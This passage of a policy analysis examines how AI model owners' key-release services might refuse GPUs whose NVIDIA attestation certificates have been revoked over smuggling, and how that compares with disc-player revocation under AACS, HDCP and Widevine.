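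Model owners can also act without new hardware, because the H100s and B200s that smugglers have already sold contain the identity keys that attestation needs. An owner that already runs a key-release service to protect its weights only needs to add a few lines to the service's policy to refuse revoked chips. A control built into the chip would require new chips, or firmware that a smuggler's customer has good reason not to install.

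NVIDIA similarly describes attestation as the point where "the business agreement becomes enforceable" (NVIDIA), meaning the agreement between a model owner and its customer. An owner could add a term requiring lawfully obtained GPUs, and the key-release service would then enforce it, at least for chips that NVIDIA has identified and revoked.

### Refusals that the owner never chose

An owner can also refuse revoked chips without having thought about them. NVIDIA's licence terms define NRAS as a service that compares a device's evidence with known-good values and returns a "signed pass or fail report" (NVIDIA). If NRAS fails a GPU because of its certificate, and the owner's policy requires only a pass, the machine gets no key. NVIDIA's verification software likewise requires a "good" status unless someone changes the setting.

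On this view, calling the model owner an enforcer would be technically right but not very informative. The owner is like a shop whose card terminal declines a customer's card. The shop keeps the goods, but the bank made the decision, and the cashier can't see the reason or reverse it.

The two accounts disagree about whether the owner had a choice. It did, but how much work the choice takes depends on its software. If NRAS returns an error with no usable claims, the owner doesn't know whether the GPU's firmware was sound, and releasing the key anyway would be reckless. To make a sensible exception, it would have to run NVIDIA's software itself, relax the status requirement and check the remaining results. Few owners will build that for one customer. Under Trustee's default release policy, by contrast, a revoked GPU may get the key unless the owner tightens the rules.

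Most owners will probably keep the default settings, so the companies that write them will strongly influence how many revoked chips get keys. If the default refuses revoked chips, an owner that keeps it is mainly passing on NVIDIA's decision. An owner becomes more of an enforcer when it adds its own revocation list, requires a certificate check that its software doesn't, or refuses a customer's request for an exception.

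### What owners gain and lose by refusing

Model owners have their own reason to refuse a chip whose signing key has leaked, because they want to protect their weights. But refusing a diverted chip with a sound key gives them little protection and may lose them a paying customer. An owner that accepts no customers in China loses no revenue when a smuggled GPU there fails the check. It does risk losing revenue when the chip belongs to a customer it serves, such as a company in a permitted country that unknowingly bought diverted servers from a reseller.

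A simple model shows how the two cases interact. Let *p* be the chance that a revoked certificate reflects a leaked key or another real threat to the weights. Let *L* be the owner's loss if someone steals them, and *M* the profit it gives up by turning away an honest customer. Releasing the key risks *p* × *L*, and refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *M*. Refusing is the better choice when

p > M / (L + M)

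If stolen weights would cost the owner $100 million and the customer is worth $1 million, the owner should refuse to release the key when the chance of a leak is above 1/101, or about 1%. For a customer worth $10 million, the threshold is about 9%. These amounts are only illustrations, but owners of expensive models should refuse even when they think a leak is unlikely.

If NVIDIA stated clearly that it had revoked a certificate only because of diversion, *p* would fall, perhaps below the threshold, and the owner would lose its selfish reason to refuse. Giving the reason would therefore weaken the checkpoint, although it would be fairer to the customer.

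Competition also affects *M*. If only one owner refuses, the customer can move to a rival's model, and the owner loses the whole contract. If every owner refuses, the customer has to replace its GPUs or use an open-weight model, and a customer that replaces its GPUs may stay. Owners might therefore accept a common rule that none of them would adopt alone. A legal duty could serve as that rule if it applied to all the important competitors.

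The direct cost of checking is small for a model owner that already attests GPUs, but liability could be expensive. Under NVIDIA's terms, a company that builds a product on NVIDIA's attestation is, as between the two of them, fully responsible for that product and assumes all related liability. If NVIDIA revoked a hospital's GPU by mistake and the model owner's service then refused it, any claim the hospital had would be against the model owner, which might find it hard to pass the cost to NVIDIA. A model owner that caches NVIDIA's results must also tell its customers how to fix any security problem behind a revocation, but if a chip was revoked because it was diverted, there may be nothing to fix.

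Owners can limit this exposure in their contracts with customers. A customer could promise that it obtained its GPUs lawfully and accept that the owner may withhold the key while NVIDIA lists any of those GPUs' certificates as revoked. In return, the owner could agree to refund the fees for that period if NVIDIA later reversed the revocation.

Mistakes would also make up a larger share of the service's refusals than of NVIDIA's revocations, because lawful operators are more likely to be model owners' customers. Suppose NVIDIA revokes 100,000 GPUs, of which 98,000 are diverted and 2,000 (2%) are in lawful hands. If 2% of the diverted GPUs and 10% of the lawful ones ever request a key for someone else's model, the service would refuse 1,960 diverted GPUs and 200 lawful ones, so about 9% of its refusals would be mistakes. If each of the 200 were in a different eight-GPU server, the mistakes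 would also stop 1,400 GPUs that NVIDIA had not revoked.

Owners outside the United States would see the same revocation status as American ones. Suppose NVIDIA revoked a GPU because its export broke US rules, and a French company's customer was using it. The French company would have to refuse the GPU only if French law, or American rules that reached the company, required it. Otherwise, the company would weigh the risk of a leaked key against the value of its customer. If the French government regarded the revocation as foreign interference, it might forbid the company to act on it.

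### Proposals from lawmakers and researchers, and NVIDIA's objections

The public debate has mostly been about controls inside the chip. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, a US lawmaker proposed in 2025 to require AI chips to verify their location and to restrict whether they could start up, to stop them being smuggled to China. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described a similar control called offline licensing, under which a chip would need a signed, periodically renewed licence to keep running.

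Blocking a chip from starting, or stopping it when its licence runs out, doesn't depend on a model owner. Either would prevent the chip from training models or running open ones, which a key-release service can't do. But both require a mechanism that can switch off hardware after its sale, and NVIDIA objects to such mechanisms.

MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its AI chips. In August 2025, David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, responded by setting out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He was addressing both the American policymakers who wanted such controls and others who suspected that they already existed.

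His main argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. As a precedent he cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to recover the keys. Researchers found flaws that would have let outsiders tamper with the system, and users distrusted it because the government had access. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides that the buyer shouldn't be driving.

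Reber accepts remote-control features such as a phone's remote wipe because they are optional software that the user controls, and he says NVIDIA supports software that works "with the user's knowledge and consent".

Certificate revocation falls between his two categories. Unlike a kill switch, it disables nothing in the chip, and the operator chooses whether to turn on confidential mode and run someone else's encrypted model. But the operator can't opt out of a revocation, and NVIDIA can revoke a certificate years after selling the chip. Reber's worry about single points of failure also applies, on a smaller scale. Anyone who gained control of NVIDIA's status service could report lawful GPUs worldwide as revoked and deny their operators new keys, although the GPUs would keep working.

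The statement doesn't mention certificates or attestation, so it doesn't rule out revoking diverted chips, but it makes such a policy harder for NVIDIA to defend. A Chinese regulator could point to the first revoked GPU as evidence that the company keeps control over hardware it has sold. NVIDIA could answer that it only published the certificate's status and that other companies decided to withhold their models, while those companies could say they only acted on the status NVIDIA published.

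Companies that sell key-release products mostly present attestation as a way to protect weights and customers' data. Fortanix promises that the customer never has custody of the keys, and Intel markets its product as independent of the cloud provider. A model owner that bought such a product to prevent theft might be surprised to learn that the product also helps enforce export controls.

The law could largely settle whether model owners become enforcers. If it required owners to refuse revoked chips, they would clearly be enforcers, and their incentives would matter less. If a government could order NVIDIA to revoke particular chips, NVIDIA would also be carrying out someone else's decision, and the power over revocation would ultimately belong to that government.

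### How copy protection revokes devices

Film studios have used a similar arrangement for two decades. They encrypt films, license manufacturers to build players that can decrypt them, and cut off players whose keys have leaked. Three systems divide these tasks differently.

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which the company AACS LA licenses, protects films on Blu-ray discs. According to AACS LA's *AACS Content Participant Agreement* (2009), each player has device keys, and each disc carries a Media Key Block, encrypted data from which a player with valid keys can calculate the key it needs. AACS LA revokes a player by directing the release of information that makes its device keys useless. Studios order the key blocks from AACS LA, pay for them and put them on their new discs.

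A revoked player can't work out the key from a new disc, so studios enforce revocation through the discs they release, without a server. The studios don't choose which players are revoked.

AACS LA used this power in April 2007, after hackers had extracted keys from two programs that played films on PCs, Corel's WinDVD and CyberLink's PowerDVD. AACS LA announced that it had expired the programs' keys in cooperation with the manufacturers, and told users to get new keys through an online update. Manufacturers could see that customers had updated before discs with the expiry data reached the shops.

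Users who had done nothing wrong also had to install the update. It was free, and stand-alone players were unaffected, according to Fox News (2015). But Corel warned users that all playback of protected discs would stop if they didn't install it. Neowin's *Corel updates WinDVD to stop AACS hackers* described this as puzzling, because under the AACS specification a revoked player fails only on titles made after the revocation.

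The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007) called the revocation of two programs "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone who used them, whether they traded pirated films or only watched discs they had bought. The digital-rights group EFF added that pirated copies carried no revocation data, so the revocation inconvenienced paying customers but not people who downloaded films illegally. The security benefit was also brief, because in late May, about five weeks after the announcement, someone published a key that worked on the next version of the key block.

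High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) protects video sent over the cable between a player and a screen. Its licensing agency, Digital Content Protection, a wholly owned subsidiary of Intel, tells studios which devices it has revoked. The studios distribute that list with their films so that a player can refuse to send the picture to a revoked screen.

The HDCP licence is unusually specific about who can order a revocation. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) allows it in three situations:

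- The same set of device keys turns up in more than one product.
- Somebody has leaked, lost or stolen the keys.
- The NSA, a court or another competent government authority requires it.

If the manufacturer that received the keys objects, the agency can't proceed until an arbitrator, or in some cases a court, finds that the grounds probably exist. The agency can't revoke a device merely because the manufacturer broke the licence or built a product line that doesn't follow the rules. It can reverse a revocation by sending studios a new list without the device. The person who bought the screen has no part in this procedure.

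If those rules applied to GPUs, an issuer could revoke a chip over a leaked signing key, but not over smuggling alone. A smuggled chip's key is intact and its sale resembles a broken agreement, so the issuer could revoke the chip only if a court or government authority required it.

Widevine, Google's system for streaming video, is the closest of the three to a key-release service, because a licence server sends the key over the network when a viewer starts a film. Google revokes the credentials of compromised devices, and the licence server can refuse those devices. Microsoft divided the work similarly for Windows Media. It kept a list of revoked products, which content providers, or the companies that issued licences for them, regularly downloaded.

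Streaming services can send a less secure device only the key to a low-resolution version of a film, rather than refusing to play it. Similarly, a model owner could encrypt a smaller model under a separate key and release only that key to GPUs on hold while NVIDIA investigates. The customer would keep a working service, and the owner would risk only the smaller model's less valuable weights.

### Where GPUs differ from disc players

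Corel could repair its customers' players by sending them new keys, but NVIDIA can't replace the identity key in a GPU's fuses. A grace period like the one in 2007, when users could update before the new discs arrived, would therefore help GPU customers only if it gave them enough time to order replacement hardware. NVIDIA could still lift a hold placed by mistake.

A revoked player also loses most of its value, because it can't play new films from any studio that uses the system. Revocation was therefore a serious threat to player manufacturers, but it would be a mild one to most buyers of smuggled GPUs, because their work needs no key.

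A leaked player key put every film on disc at risk, so all the studios gained from cutting off that player. Model owners would share such an interest only if a signing key leaked.

The 2009 AACS agreement also let the largest studios object to changes that would harm the system's security, and a majority of them could take the dispute to three arbitrators in New York. NVIDIA's attestation terms give model owners no comparable say in how the company runs its status service. In HDCP, a manufacturer separate from the issuer has a reason to defend its devices against a mistaken revocation. NVIDIA both makes the GPU and issues its certificate, so its GPUs have no separate manufacturer to defend them.

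In 2007, viewers whose players were revoked turned to the makers, Corel or CyberLink, for an update, and the studios that distributed the revocation could stay in the background. By contrast, a company refused a model key would turn to the model owner, because it has a contract with the model owner and pays its invoices, but the model owner couldn't restore the certificate.
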